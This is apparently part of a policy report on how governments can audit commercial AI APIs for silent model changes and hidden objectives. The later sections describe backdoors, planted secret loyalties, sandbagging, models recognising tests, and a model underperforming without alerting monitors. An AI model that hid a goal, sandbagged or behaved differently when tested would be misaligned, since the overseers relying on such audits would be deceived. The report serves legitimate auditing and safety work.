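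An even simpler fingerprint comes from asking a model to "name a random number between 1 and 100". Models are bad at choosing randomly, and each favours different numbers. Bruckner (2026), in *One Token Is Enough*, found that Qwen3-Max answered 42 in all 30 attempts, while Claude Sonnet 5 mostly chose 47. Bruckner put ten such questions in four languages to 165 models, for about $34 in total. With all 40 combinations of question and language, and the threshold set so that false alarms and misses were equally common, each occurred 7.3% of the time. With a smaller check of 240 requests, each occurred 9.5% of the time. A ministry that ran the full check every week would get nearly four false alarms a year from an unchanged model. The method excludes models that always reason before they answer, including some flagship systems.

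Customers often pay for how much a model reasons, too, and a reseller can turn that setting down without telling them. Zhang, Zhang and Liu (2026), in *Did You Get the Reasoning You Paid For?*, test for this by sending each puzzle twice, in random order, once asking for the paid level of effort and once for a lower level. If the service secretly treats both requests alike, each answer is equally likely to be the better one. The tester keeps a running stake that grows when the paid answer wins and shrinks when it loses. If the requests are treated alike, the chance that the stake ever grows twentyfold is at most one in twenty. The tester can therefore check the result after every pair and stop once the evidence is strong enough.

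Zhang and colleagues could certify 20 of 27 models in this way, some with as few as 14 requests. Six of seven commercial resellers failed at least one audit. A pass shows only that the paid request got better treatment than the cheaper one, so a service that sold "maximum" effort but delivered "medium" could still pass if the tester compared it with "low".

### The reference problem

All these tests except the effort audit need a trusted reference, and a government that buys a closed model from its maker does not have one. The rank-based test and API-TAIL require the model's weights. KBF uses the maker's official API as the reference, and single-token fingerprints can do the same. These two methods would suit a ministry that buys GPT or Claude through a reseller and wants to know whether it is getting the real model. But if the ministry buys directly from OpenAI or Anthropic, the official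 API is the service it wants to check.

| Test | What it compares the service with | Use on a closed model bought from its maker |
|---|---|---|
| Model equality testing | Published weights or earlier answers | Yes, against earlier answers |
| Rank-based test | A local copy of the weights | No |
| Count of surprising answers | A local copy of the weights | No |
| Knowledge-boundary questions | The maker's official API | Only against earlier answers |
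| Single-token fingerprints | A deployment the tester trusts | Only against earlier answers, and not if the model always reasons first |
| Reasoning-effort audit | The same service at lower effort | Yes, but only for effort |

The only reference left is the service's own past answers. A ministry can use them to test whether the service behaves the same in June as it did in May, but not whether the service in May was the model the provider advertised. If the provider had substituted a cheaper version on the first day, later comparisons would not reveal it.

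Some closed models are available both from their maker and through a large cloud company. A ministry could compare the two services, but if they differed, it could not tell which of them, if either, was serving the original model. Bruckner compared GPT-4 on OpenAI's own API and on Microsoft's Azure and found that the two services behaved differently. The distance between their fingerprints was 0.392, where two samples from the same model typically differ by 0.140 and two different models by 0.463.

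### Watching a service against its own past

Repeatedly comparing a model's answers with its past ones can cost very little. Before a model writes a token, it computes a probability for every token it might write, and some APIs return the logarithms of the highest ones. In their log-probability study, Chauvin and colleagues sent the letter "x" to each endpoint every hour and asked for one token in reply. The returned values fluctuate even when the model hasn't changed, because servers process many customers' requests together and successive requests may reach different machines. The researchers therefore compared averages over neighbouring windows of 24 readings and flagged only very large jumps. In laboratory tests, the method could detect a single step of fine-tuning.

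The researchers monitored 189 endpoints for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, none of them on OpenAI's 19 endpoints. Most of the changes affected models with published weights, which customers might expect to be the most stable. When the researchers asked about some of the earlier changes, xAI and the hosting company Fireworks did not reply. Two other hosts, Lambda and Nebius, said they could not share details, and Nebius added that it makes changes regularly.

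This method needs log-probabilities, and only 23% of the endpoints that the researchers could reach on the marketplace OpenRouter returned them. Cai and colleagues list Anthropic among the providers that did not offer log-probabilities in March 2025.

A later method needs only the model's text output. It uses prompts for which two tokens are almost tied as the model's first choice. With the randomness setting at its minimum, a model should nearly always pick its top choice, but on these prompts its answer varies between the two. Even a tiny change to the model can break the tie, leaving only one answer. Chauvin and colleagues found such prompts by sending short inputs three times each and keeping those that gave different answers. They then monitored 53 endpoints for 23 days and saw lasting changes on eight. Together AI, which hosted one of the eight, had publicly disclosed that it had redirected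 requests for an older Mistral model to an entirely different one, twice the size. The researchers estimate that hourly checks would cost about 50 cents a year per endpoint at the prices they paid, but they studied only cheap models. The method failed on two endpoints that hid the model's reasoning, because the tester could not see the first token the model wrote.

Both methods can reveal that something changed, but not whether the cause was new weights, new chips or new hidden instructions, or whether the change matters to the customer. Gao and colleagues found that the statistical distance between two services explained only about 39% of the variation in how much their scores on a coding test differed. A service can therefore change a lot by this measure and still do the ministry's work equally well.

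These checks can also miss harmful changes. A prompt consisting of the letter "x" will never set off a filter for biology or hacking. A provider that shortened its answers at busy times might leave the first token unchanged. The checks are most sensitive to changes that affect the whole model. To detect changes in filters, a ministry has to send requests that come close to what the filters block.

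The provider's own labels are a poor substitute for such checks. Many providers sell dated versions, such as gpt-4o-2024-08-06, and customers treat them as fixed. OpenAI has also returned a code with each answer, meant to identify the configuration that produced it. Ristea and Mavroudis collected 69,600 of these codes between March and May 2026, under six model names, using the same prompt, account and settings every time. They received 37 different codes from the dated version with the fewest, and 223 from gpt-4.1. No code appeared in more than 18.8% of the answers for its model name. OpenAI now marks the field as deprecated and has left it out of its newer API.

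These codes may change much more often than the model's behaviour. The log-probability study detected no change in gpt-4o-2024-08-06 between June and December 2025, while Ristea and Mavroudis counted 129 codes for the same version in two months of 2026. The periods differ, so the comparison is only suggestive. But if a code changes whenever a request reaches a different group of servers, a ministry cannot use it to decide when to repeat its tests.

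None of this proves that the model is unchanged if the provider wants to hide a change. The provider could recognise the test prompts and send them to the old model, or tune the new model to give the old answers. Ristea and Mavroudis conclude that no set of test prompts can catch a provider that has tuned its model to pass them. Remote attestation, in which the provider's hardware signs a statement of what it is running, could give stronger evidence, but only with the provider's cooperation.

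### How many requests it takes to notice a change that matters

To find out whether a change matters, the ministry has to measure something it cares about. Wrongful refusals, in which the service declines a legitimate request, are a good example because they are easy to count and a new filter can increase them overnight. Suppose the service wrongly refused 2% of requests in May, and the ministry wants to notice a rise to 4%. It compares a sample from May with a new sample of the same size. The number of requests needed in each is approximately:

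n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance level and the 0.84 to a power of 80%, which means the ministry would miss a rise from p₁ to p₂ one time in five. With p₁ = 0.02 and p₂ = 0.04, the formula gives 7.84 × (0.0196 + 0.0384) ÷ 0.0004, or about 1,140 requests in each sample. The ministry would expect about 23 wrongful refusals in the first sample and 46 in the second.

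The difference between the two rates appears squared in the formula, so small changes are expensive to detect.

| Rise in wrongful refusals | Requests needed in each sample |
|---|---|
| From 2% to 6% | 370 |
| From 2% to 4% | 1,140 |
| From 2% to 3% | 3,800 |
| From 2% to 2.5% | 13,800 |

Like the bound for clean records, the calculation assumes independent requests, so the 1,140 prompts should all be different. It also assumes a single comparison. A ministry that compared samples every week at the 5% significance level would expect two or three false alarms a year from an unchanged service. At the 0.1% level, it would expect about one every twenty years, but would need roughly 2,480 requests in each sample to have the same chance of detecting a real change.

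Faults that affect only some requests are harder to detect. At the peak of Anthropic's faults in 2025, 16% of requests to one model were affected. If the other 84% had still failed 2% of the time, the affected requests would have had to fail about 14.5% of the time to raise the overall rate to 4%. A milder fault could have gone undetected for weeks in samples of 1,140.

### A monitoring routine

Given these costs, it makes sense to run a cheap check often and a larger one less often or after an alarm. Chauvin and colleagues recommend log-probability tracking for the cheap check. A ministry could set up its monitoring as follows.

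1. Request a dated version of the model, leave automatic fallback to other models switched off, and fix every setting that the API exposes. Store each response in full, including the model name and any record of a refusal.
2. Write two sets of prompts and keep them private. One is a few dozen short prompts with stable or nearly tied answers. The other is at least 1,140 different requests based on the ministry's real work, including some legitimate ones that come close to the provider's filters.
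3. Run both sets at least twice in the week of the original tests. The difference between the runs shows how much the service varies from day to day, and the ministry can set its alarm thresholds accordingly.
4. Repeat the short prompts every day and the long set every month. Use the account that the staff use, and spread the requests over working hours among ordinary traffic. If the short prompts raise an alarm, run the long set immediately.
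5. Send the same prompts to a downloaded model on the ministry's own machines. If that model's results shift as well, the cause is probably in the ministry's own software.

If the ministry uses a language model from another provider to grade the answers, an update to that model can look like a change in the service. The ministry can check for this by having the grader mark the stored answers from May again. If the marks differ from the original ones, the grader has changed.

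Fixed prompts make comparison easy, but each run shows them to the provider again. The ministry should also test some new requests each month, drawn from the same kind of work. It won't have earlier answers to these requests, but it can still compare the rate of wrongful refusals with the rate in May. If results look stable on the fixed prompts but are noticeably worse on the new ones, the provider may be treating familiar prompts differently, or the ministry's work may have changed.

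The daily check is meant to catch short-lived changes. OpenAI began to withdraw its GPT-4o update after three days, so a monthly run would probably have missed a similar update. The routine would have been little help in detecting the covert safeguard on Fable 5, which probably took effect too rarely to appear in a monthly sample.

If the alarm recurs in a repeat run and checks find no cause in the ministry's own software, the ministry should ask the provider what happened. The experience of Chauvin and colleagues suggests that the provider may not answer unless a contract requires it to give notice of changes. Without an explanation, the ministry should treat its May results as out of date for the affected tasks and run the original tests again. It should also keep the old answers, since it will have no other record of how the earlier service behaved.

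## Could a model pass every test and still have a hidden objective?

A hidden objective is a goal that a model works towards without disclosing it, and that its users and developers did not legitimately intend. If a ministry finds no difference between the model's answers in May and its answers in June, it has evidence that the service is stable. But if the model had a hidden objective in May, it probably still has one in June.

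A hidden objective can arise without anyone planting it. CNAS's *Off Target* (2026) describes an agent trained to reach a coin in obstacle courses. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the course. When the coin was elsewhere, the agent ignored it and went right. Going right and getting the coin had required the same behaviour on every training course, so a perfect score there could not show which of the two the agent had learned to do.

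### Why random tests miss a rare trigger

Random testing finds a failure only if the failure occurs often enough in ordinary requests, and a backdoor's trigger may never appear in them. If the trigger is one particular string of ten tokens, and the model has a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are (10⁵)¹⁰ = 10⁵⁰ possible strings. A tester who sent ten million of them would have a one in 10⁴³ chance of including the trigger.

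A trigger can also consist of ordinary features of a text. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026), a report for the think tank IAPS, describes a hypothetical coding model that writes exploitable bugs only when it detects signs of an American code base. A tester can guess at conditions like this, but there may be too many combinations to try. For example, 200 countries, 1,000 policy topics and 50 types of document give ten million combinations, and 10,000 tests would cover at most 0.1% of them. A tester who rightly suspected one country would have only 50,000 left to try.

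A clean test record still puts an upper limit on the failure rate in ordinary traffic, but anyone who knows the trigger for a hidden objective can choose when to use it. A bidder, for example, could put the trigger in the tender document for an important contract.

### A proof that some backdoors escape every query

With better guesses, testers might find some triggers. But Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that no feasible amount of querying would reveal others. In the paper's example, a bank hires an outside company to train a classifier that sorts loan applications into "approve" and "reject". The company could keep a secret way to get any application approved.

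The proof assumes that one-way functions exist, which are functions a computer can evaluate quickly but cannot feasibly run backwards. Nobody has proved that they do, though most of modern cryptography depends on them.

Under this assumption, the theorem holds for every method of training a classifier. A dishonest trainer can produce a classifier with a backdoor and a secret key that lets the trainer change the result for any input by altering the input slightly. An observer who lacks the key and can only send queries cannot, in any feasible amount of time, tell the classifier from an honest one or find even one input on which the two differ. Seeing examples of altered inputs doesn't help the observer make new ones.

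The proof relies on digital signatures, which only the holder of a secret key can produce. Finding an input that triggers the backdoor is as hard as forging a signature. The classifier's accuracy on ordinary data stays the same, so accuracy tests can't detect the backdoor.

The theorem does not formally cover today's language models, which generate text, partly at random, instead of choosing between two labels. But its argument does not depend on what the output means, and an API provider has more freedom than the theorem's dishonest trainer because it controls the serving stack as well as the model. The limit on what queries can reveal therefore very probably applies to language models behind an API. The theorem shows what a deceptive provider could do, but it is no evidence that any provider has done it. An accidental flaw would be unlikely to have this cryptographic structure.

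Goldwasser and colleagues also proved a stronger result about observers who have the weights and the training data. That result covers only simple networks with one hidden layer, whereas large language models have dozens of layers.

Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, found a limit on how well an attacker can hide a backdoor installed through training data. Many backdoors enter a model this way, through poisoned examples that pair a trigger with the behaviour the attacker wants. The training procedure in effect learns the trigger rule from these examples, so a defender with the weights and as many labelled examples could run the same procedure to recover the rule. In tests on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, Kaneko found no backdoor that both worked for the attacker and resisted recovery.

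This result does not help an API customer, who has neither the weights nor a collection of known triggers. It also concerns recovering a trigger rule, not finding out whether a backdoor exists. It does not cover backdoors that someone, such as the provider, could write directly into the weights.

### What auditors find in models with known secrets

Researchers measure how well detection works by running auditing games. One team trains a model to have a secret, and another team tries to find it.

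In a game that Anthropic ran in 2025, four teams looked for a model's hidden objective, which was to exploit flaws in the scoring system used to train it. The three teams that had the weights and the training data found it, and the fourth, which had only API access, did not. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) cites this contrast in discussing how much access auditors need. However, the game had only one API team and could not separate the value of the weights from that of the training data.

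In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) tested detection on a larger scale. They built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret geopolitical loyalty, and trained each not to confess it. An AI agent running on Anthropic's small Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. After each investigation it made ten guesses, and one correct guess counted as a success.

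With ordinary chat access, the agent succeeded 35.5% of the time. The best tool raised this to 58.0% by having the model continue many pieces of raw text outside the chat format. Commercial chat APIs often do not allow this, so the lower figure is closer to what a ministry could achieve. The agent did well on behaviours that show up in ordinary replies, such as flattery. Better tools helped less on the models trained most thoroughly not to confess, and on some of these they helped little.

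*Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) reports much lower detection rates. Lamerton and Roger trained models to favour a particular politician in narrow circumstances and to act as normal assistants otherwise. In the narrow circumstances, the three main models showed the loyalty about 70% of the time. Auditors who did not know whom the models favoured tried five standard techniques on seven versions, at three levels of background knowledge. None of the resulting 3,150 answers revealed the loyalty, even though some auditors knew the circumstances that activated it.

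Auditors who knew the politician's name did better, but no technique succeeded more than 17% of the time. An automated auditor given both the name and the circumstances drew out loyal behaviour in 40% to 50% of its attempts on the main models. But one model with no planted loyalty also gave loyal-looking answers in 70% of attempts, so such answers were weak evidence of a planted loyalty. All these models were small by current standards, and a stronger auditor might do better. Even so, a broad habit like flattery seems much easier to find than a loyalty that appears in only a few situations.

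### When a model hides what it can do

A model may also conceal an ability by deliberately doing badly on a test, which researchers call sandbagging. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a game that UK AISI and two outside organisations used to study this. A red team prepared five models, two of which underperformed on some tests unless the request contained a password. The other three did not sandbag but had odd habits, such as using double negatives, meant to mislead the auditors. The auditors, a blue team of three or four people, had to identify which models were sandbagging.

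In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours and could read transcripts, try different prompts and examine the models' internal activity. It judged one of the five models correctly, missing one sandbagger and wrongly accusing all three honest models. In the second phase, it had another 80 person-hours and could retrain the models, and it got two right. Random guessing would have got two or three right on average.

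Retraining on a single correct worked example brought both sandbaggers up to full performance. But it sometimes improved honest models too, so an improvement did not prove that a model had been sandbagging. A tester who only wants to know how capable a model is can accept this ambiguity, but a government would need stronger evidence to accuse a provider of deception. The game involved a single blue team and few models, so its results can't establish a general detection rate. The red team also directly trained the models to underperform, and sandbagging that arises on its own might be easier or harder to find.

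Frontier models can already sandbag, or deliberately underperform, when told to. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra could do this without alerting monitors designed to catch it.

### When more queries can replace access to internals

Many auditors will never get a model's weights, so it matters whether they can compensate with more tests. In a November 2026 study, Goyal and colleagues varied the auditor's access to the model's internals, number of queries, and computing power. For each combination, they trained a probe, a small neural network that carries out the audit, and used its size to represent computing power.

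They set the probe three tasks:

- **Fairness:** estimate how far a classifier's average predictions differ between two groups of people.
- **Manipulation:** detect when a developer answers a query with the model's response to a different input.
- **Lies:** decide whether a language model's reply is a lie. The replies came from four models with downloadable weights, the largest with 72 billion parameters.

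The researchers scored the probe on the last two tasks by how often it rated a dishonest answer more suspicious than an honest one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

| Task | Result from outputs alone | Gain from seeing internals | Gain from more queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness | Quite accurate with 100 queries and a large probe | Error falls by 0.01 to 0.03 | Error falls by 0.04 to 0.10 with larger probes |
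| Manipulation | About 0.50, however many queries | About 0.19 in total | Little beyond 100 queries per model |
| Lies | 0.90 with 3,000 transcripts | About 0.13 from the last hidden layer, 0.01 or less from each further layer | 0.17 without hidden layers, 0.06 with them |

More queries could replace access to internals in the fairness audit because unequal treatment is visible in the outputs. A ministry can find out whether a service treats two groups of applicants differently by sending enough requests through the API. A larger probe also cut the error in this audit by 0.02 to 0.10.

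In the manipulation audit, querying the model could not replace access to its internals. A plausible yes or no does not reveal whether it is really the answer to a different input, and collecting more such answers does not change that. Some of the gain from internal access came from the raw score behind the yes or no, and the rest came from the first and last hidden layers. Larger probes rarely helped.

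The lie audit fell in between. A probe with 100 transcripts and one hidden layer scored 0.92, slightly better than one with 3,000 transcripts and no hidden layers. A probe with 3,000 transcripts and one hidden layer scored 0.98. More transcripts could make up for the missing layers on Mistral's model, but not on average across the four models. Extra computing power added at most 0.035 to the score when the probe had 3,000 transcripts.

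These probes learned mostly to recognise the kind of lie in their training examples, in which the researchers had told the model to deceive. With full access and the most data, the average score fell from 0.99 on familiar lies to 0.67 on new types. On one new type, the probes for two of the models did no better than chance. More transcripts often made the results on new types worse, and more access also made them worse for some types.

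Goyal and colleagues could train their probes because they knew which answers were lies. An auditor who suspects a foreign model of an unknown loyalty has no labelled examples of it, which seriously limits the use of such probes for finding a hidden objective. The first two tasks also used very small classifiers, so their exact figures are weak evidence about large language models.

### When a model recognises the test

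A model with a hidden objective could also pass by noticing that it is in a test and behaving well until the test ends. If it recognises a share q of n tests and always behaves well in those, only the other n × (1 − q) tests are evidence of how it behaves in real use. By the rule of three, 1,000 clean tests put the upper limit on the failure rate at 0.3%, but with q = 0.5 the limit rises to 0.6%. With q = 0.99, only ten tests count, and the model could misbehave in about a quarter of real cases.

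Nobody knows q for a frontier model. Testers usually estimate it by searching the model's written reasoning for remarks about being in a test. Apollo Research, a safety organisation, did this in its tests of Astra for OpenAI. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) reports that UK AISI also tried asking Claude models afterwards.

| Measurement | Earlier model | Later model |
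|---|---|---|
| Remarks about a test in Apollo's scenarios | GPT-5.5: 27.7% | GPT-6 Astra: 41.1% |
| Signs of test awareness in OpenAI's replays of real coding tasks | GPT-5.6 Sol: 2.8% | GPT-6 Astra: 9.6% |
| Spontaneous mentions of a test, measured by UK AISI | Claude Opus 4.5: 11.0% | Claude Opus 4.6: 2.3% |
| Correct identification of a test when asked afterwards | Claude Opus 4.5: 12.5% | Claude Opus 4.6: 45.5% |

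The rate in Apollo's scenarios was 50.6% at Astra's maximum reasoning effort. Apollo concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence for or against its alignment, partly because the testing had lasted only three days. Fortune's *‘I think you’re testing me’* (2025) reported that Apollo had raised a similar doubt about Claude Sonnet 4.5 a year earlier.

The Claude figures show why counting a model's remarks about being tested can mislead. Opus 4.6 recognised tests far more often than its predecessor when UK AISI asked, but mentioned them far less often on its own. A low count may therefore mean that a model doesn't recognise tests or that it recognises them without saying so. The same doubt applies to a result in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), where six models with downloadable weights expressed no awareness of being tested in at least 93.9%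 of their answers to an honesty benchmark. A ministry cannot count these remarks at all if the provider shows customers only a summary of the model's reasoning, as happens with Claude.

A model's remark about being tested doesn't prove that it behaved differently because it noticed the test. But there is some evidence that awareness of testing affects behaviour. CNAS reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved more often when Anthropic suppressed the parts of the model associated with recognising tests.

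Testers can make tests harder for a model to recognise by making them resemble real use. OpenAI took 54,218 real coding tasks from its own staff and had Astra and Sol each write the next step. Astra received 53% fewer flags for serious misbehaviour than Sol. The reduction was about 57% when OpenAI left out cases in which either model seemed to notice a test, so the improvement isn't explained by awareness the models expressed, though it might be explained by awareness they didn't express. A ministry can get a similar advantage by resending a random sample of its own past requests, because little in them would look like a test. This doesn't help with a trigger that never appeared in the ministry's traffic.

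### How likely is a secret loyalty?

A secret loyalty is a hidden disposition to favour a particular person, company or state. Banerjee and Aarne argue that the incentive to create one grows as governments use AI for intelligence analysis, policy research and software. One compromised model could influence many departments at once. They write mainly about attacks on American models by other countries or by a company's own staff. A government that buys from abroad also has to consider that the provider or its home government might have created one. The home government's official testers may have little reason to look for a loyalty to their own state.

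Banerjee and Aarne consider open political bias the least worrying form of loyalty, since evaluators can find it by asking about sensitive topics repeatedly. Basic backdoors are already feasible. In one experiment they cite, 250 malicious documents were enough to create a backdoor in models of up to 13 billion parameters. A model with a more sophisticated loyalty would scheme for its principal in many situations without needing a trigger. Banerjee and Aarne think that current models can't do this but may soon be able to. They consider black-box tests unlikely to find either basic backdoors or sophisticated loyalties.

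One reply is that such a project would be hard to hide from a provider's staff. An outsider can plant text on public websites but cannot control whether it survives filtering or has the intended effect. Instilling a precise loyalty probably requires access to the later stages of training, which mostly use private data, and colleagues might notice. An AI monitor that read samples of Lamerton and Roger's training data picked out planted examples even when these were a small share of the total, though less precisely as the share fell. But Banerjee and Aarne point out that senior executives can often override security controls and explain away unusual access. They also cite an attack that evaded an automated reviewer even when the reviewer had information about how the attack worked.

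The risk of discovery could also deter someone from planting a hidden objective. A state would risk sanctions and diplomatic damage, an employee would risk prosecution, and a provider could lose its foreign customers. Weak technical detection reduces this deterrent but doesn't remove it, because a whistleblower or a leaked file could still expose the plan.

Documented cases are also rare. In the main real-world example in *AI Integrity*, a security researcher placed text in public code repositories in 2025 that later let users bypass the safety rules of DeepSeek's R1 model. This backdoor served no state or company. CNAS adds that misalignment has so far been milder in deployed models than in experiments. This is somewhat reassuring, but if auditors rarely find planted loyalties even in experiments, the lack of known cases is weak evidence that there are none.

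A secret loyalty in any particular commercial model seems unlikely, but API tests contribute almost nothing to that judgement. The judgement depends on the provider's incentives, how many people would have to keep the secret, and how much the buying government has at stake.

A suspicious result can be hard to interpret. In November 2025, the American security company CrowdStrike reported that DeepSeek-R1 was up to about 50% more likely to write code with severe security flaws when a request mentioned subjects that the Chinese Communist Party considers sensitive, such as Tibet. The pattern looks like a backdoor aimed at particular users, but it could also be a side effect of training the model to follow the party's line, which may have linked those subjects with poor or unhelpful answers. CrowdStrike thought deliberate sabotage was unlikely.

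A government can measure an effect this large from outside by sending the same coding task many times with and without the sensitive word, but it cannot determine intent from the results. A ministry whose work involves such subjects should avoid using the model for that code whether or not the effect is intentional. To accuse DeepSeek of sabotage, it would need evidence from the training data or from people who worked on the model.

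### Would holding the weights settle the question?

R1's weights are public, but that has not resolved the ambiguity. With the weights, an auditor can use white-box methods and run tests that the provider cannot see. Lamerton and Roger cite earlier work in which simple probes on internal activity detected one well-known type of backdoored model, but nobody has established that this works on models trained to resist detection.

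The tools for reading internal activity are still unreliable. In AuditBench, they helped with some models, but none did as well as the best black-box tools. In the sandbagging game, a probe flagged one of the sandbagging models, but probes also reacted to unusual behavior in models that weren't sandbagging, and the blue team found the results hard to trust.

Donnelly and colleagues tested whether such tools could detect when a model is silently aware of being tested. They trained a model to put a special mark in its answer whenever it took a request for a test, without mentioning this in its reasoning. The mark showed them which requests the model had taken for tests. They then tried to detect this with ten linear probes, 22 versions of a method that translates internal activity into words, and a second model trained to describe that activity. None consistently did better than chance. The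 researchers consider this an easy case because their model relied on conspicuous cues. It marked its answers to almost every question from a standard multiple-choice exam, but did so in only 15% of real user conversations.

Even if a government had the weights, further training might not remove a backdoor it hadn't found. CNAS describes experiments by Anthropic researchers in which backdoored models passed standard safety tests and kept their backdoors through further safety training.

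Training data can also help an auditor. The successful teams in Anthropic's game had both the data and the weights, and Lamerton and Roger's monitor found planted examples from the data alone. Developers often publish a model's weights without its training data, so a government that downloads a model may still lack this evidence.

Banerjee and Aarne therefore recommend precautions that work even if nobody finds the hidden objective. A ministry can limit what the model is allowed to do, keep it away from sensitive systems, log its actions, and have a person review the important ones. It can also have one provider's model check another's work. Two models from the same country might share a loyalty to its government, so this check is more useful if the providers answer to different governments.

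## What access do governments get to test foreign models?

Most of the limits described so far apply to an ordinary API account. A provider can give an official tester much more access without handing over the weights. It can let the tester use the model before release, switch off the filters, reveal the full reasoning, lift the usage limits, or let the tester run analyses on the provider's machines. Researchers call this structured access, because the tester uses the model under conditions the provider controls.

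The term "structured access" comes from a 2022 paper by Toby Shevlane, who presented it as a middle course between publishing a model and keeping it private. He was mainly concerned with misuse, since a company that keeps the weights can watch how people use the model and stop those who abuse it. In 2023, Benjamin Bucknall and Robert Trager found that much safety research by outsiders needs more access than a commercial API offers, and they proposed a separate interface for research. Structured access still leaves the provider in control, which is a problem for a sceptical government because the provider may be able to watch the tests and can end the arrangement.

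Governments get this kind of access when a provider agrees to it or a law requires it. The United Kingdom depends on agreement, while the European Union has had the legal power to demand access since 2 August 2026.

### What providers give the UK by agreement

The UK set up its AI Security Institute in 2023, and leading AI companies have since voluntarily let it test their models before release (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). The institute also has a memorandum of understanding with Google DeepMind on joint research. Such memoranda are not normally enforceable in court, so the institute's published tests are better evidence of the access it actually gets.

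For GPT-6 Astra, the testers had the cyber classifiers turned off and could see the model's full reasoning, neither of which an ordinary customer gets. But they were still studying text, which is well short of white-box access.

Providers publish some of the institute's findings. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra has sections on UK AISI's tests of alignment and of monitorability, which is how well an overseer can detect what a model is doing. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) also includes alignment findings from the institute, according to the outline in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026). OpenAI writes these documents, so a reader can't tell whether it left anything out. However, the institute also publishes its own reports, and some include findings unwelcome to the companies, such as the 29.2% attack rate for Astra and the account of Mythos 5's attack on a real software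 project. This is fairly good evidence that the companies don't decide what the institute publishes, but it doesn't show whether the institute has withheld other results.

SecureBio, a private tester, gives a more detailed account of early access in its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), which covers the model's potential for biological misuse. SecureBio received access on 26 October, sent preliminary findings four days later, received updated versions on 6 November and delivered its final report on 13 November. OpenAI released the model on 17 November. SecureBio tested several variants of the same underlying model. One had the full production safeguards, one had the biological filters off, and one, which OpenAI never released, had neither biological filters nor biological safeguards trained into the model.

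With its filters off, an early variant rarely refused the requests in SecureBio's test of screening evasion. Earlier OpenAI models had refused more often with their filters off. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI fixed the weakness before anyone depended on the model, supplying a new variant that refused every request in the test. The variants with production safeguards had refused throughout, so a customer testing through the API would have seen nothing wrong. SecureBio could find the weakness only because OpenAI let it test the model separately from the filters.

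The same episode shows a drawback of early testing: the model changed while SecureBio was examining it. If SecureBio had stopped on 30 October, its findings would have described a variant that customers never received. A government that tests before release therefore needs evidence that the version on sale is the one it tested. It could also ask for the production configuration, store the answers to a private set of prompts, and compare them with the public service's answers on launch day. As with any comparison of answers, a match would not prove that the weights were the same, but a clear mismatch would show that the test results needed checking.

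### How the UK lost early access in 2026 and regained it

The US government has its own agreements with the same companies. In May 2026, it announced testing deals with Google, Microsoft and xAI, and said it had updated the memoranda behind its 2024 partnerships with Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). In early August, the administration met technology leaders to finalise a pre-release security review of advanced models. TechCentral.ie's *Trump admin to review ‘closed’ AI models before release* (2026) reported that the review would apply only to closed models, and that it was unclear whether the White House would ever publish the details.

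On 1 September, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 without first giving it to UK AISI. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*, the Financial Times reported that this was the first time a company had kept a major model from the institute before launch, and that comparable American organisations did get access. Anthropic gave no public reason. In its announcement, the company said that the model was "only available to a set of U.S. organizations" and that it was coordinating with the US government to widen access.

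Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a policy organisation in London, expected more exclusions because Washington increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, called the exclusion a "worrying precedent" and said UK AISI has more overall capacity than its American counterpart, CAISI. If Brundage is right, testing by CAISI alone would not fully replace the British tests, even for American users. Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns on AI and creators' rights, argued that an institute that relies on voluntary cooperation "has no teeth" and that governments should make independent testing compulsory.

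According to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, a Cabinet Office spokesperson said the institute had tested GPT-6 Astra before its public release only the week before. The institute's reported exclusion from Mythos 5.1 could therefore have been one company's decision about one model.

That reading became harder to defend on 24 September, when Politico reported that the White House had asked Anthropic and OpenAI not to share new models with UK AISI until the US government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, and a British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) linked the request to Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which the companies had launched on 22 September.

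A senior American official told Politico that the aim was to make sure US systems were secure before the companies shared the models with partners, and that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model". Since UK AISI tested GPT-6 Astra early, either American testers had already finished with that model or the policy was looser in practice than the official suggested. The American review is also meant to protect US systems from a model's hacking abilities, so a good result may not show what a foreign ministry wants to know, such as whether the model summarises tenders fairly.

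It isn't clear whether the White House request caused Anthropic to withhold Mythos 5.1. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) says that the White House ordered companies to stop sharing models and that this prompted Anthropic's decision. Politico's account, as Stan relays it, describes only a request and says that Anthropic appeared to have gone along with it so far. Anthropic may have seen little difference between a request and an order, since Washington had imposed export restrictions on two of its models in June.

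On 11 October, the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed the exclusion, so American developers could again give the institute early access. Neither company nor Trump's representatives had responded to Reuters when The Straits Times published *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). According to Butcher, the change covered unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind and followed private lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister.

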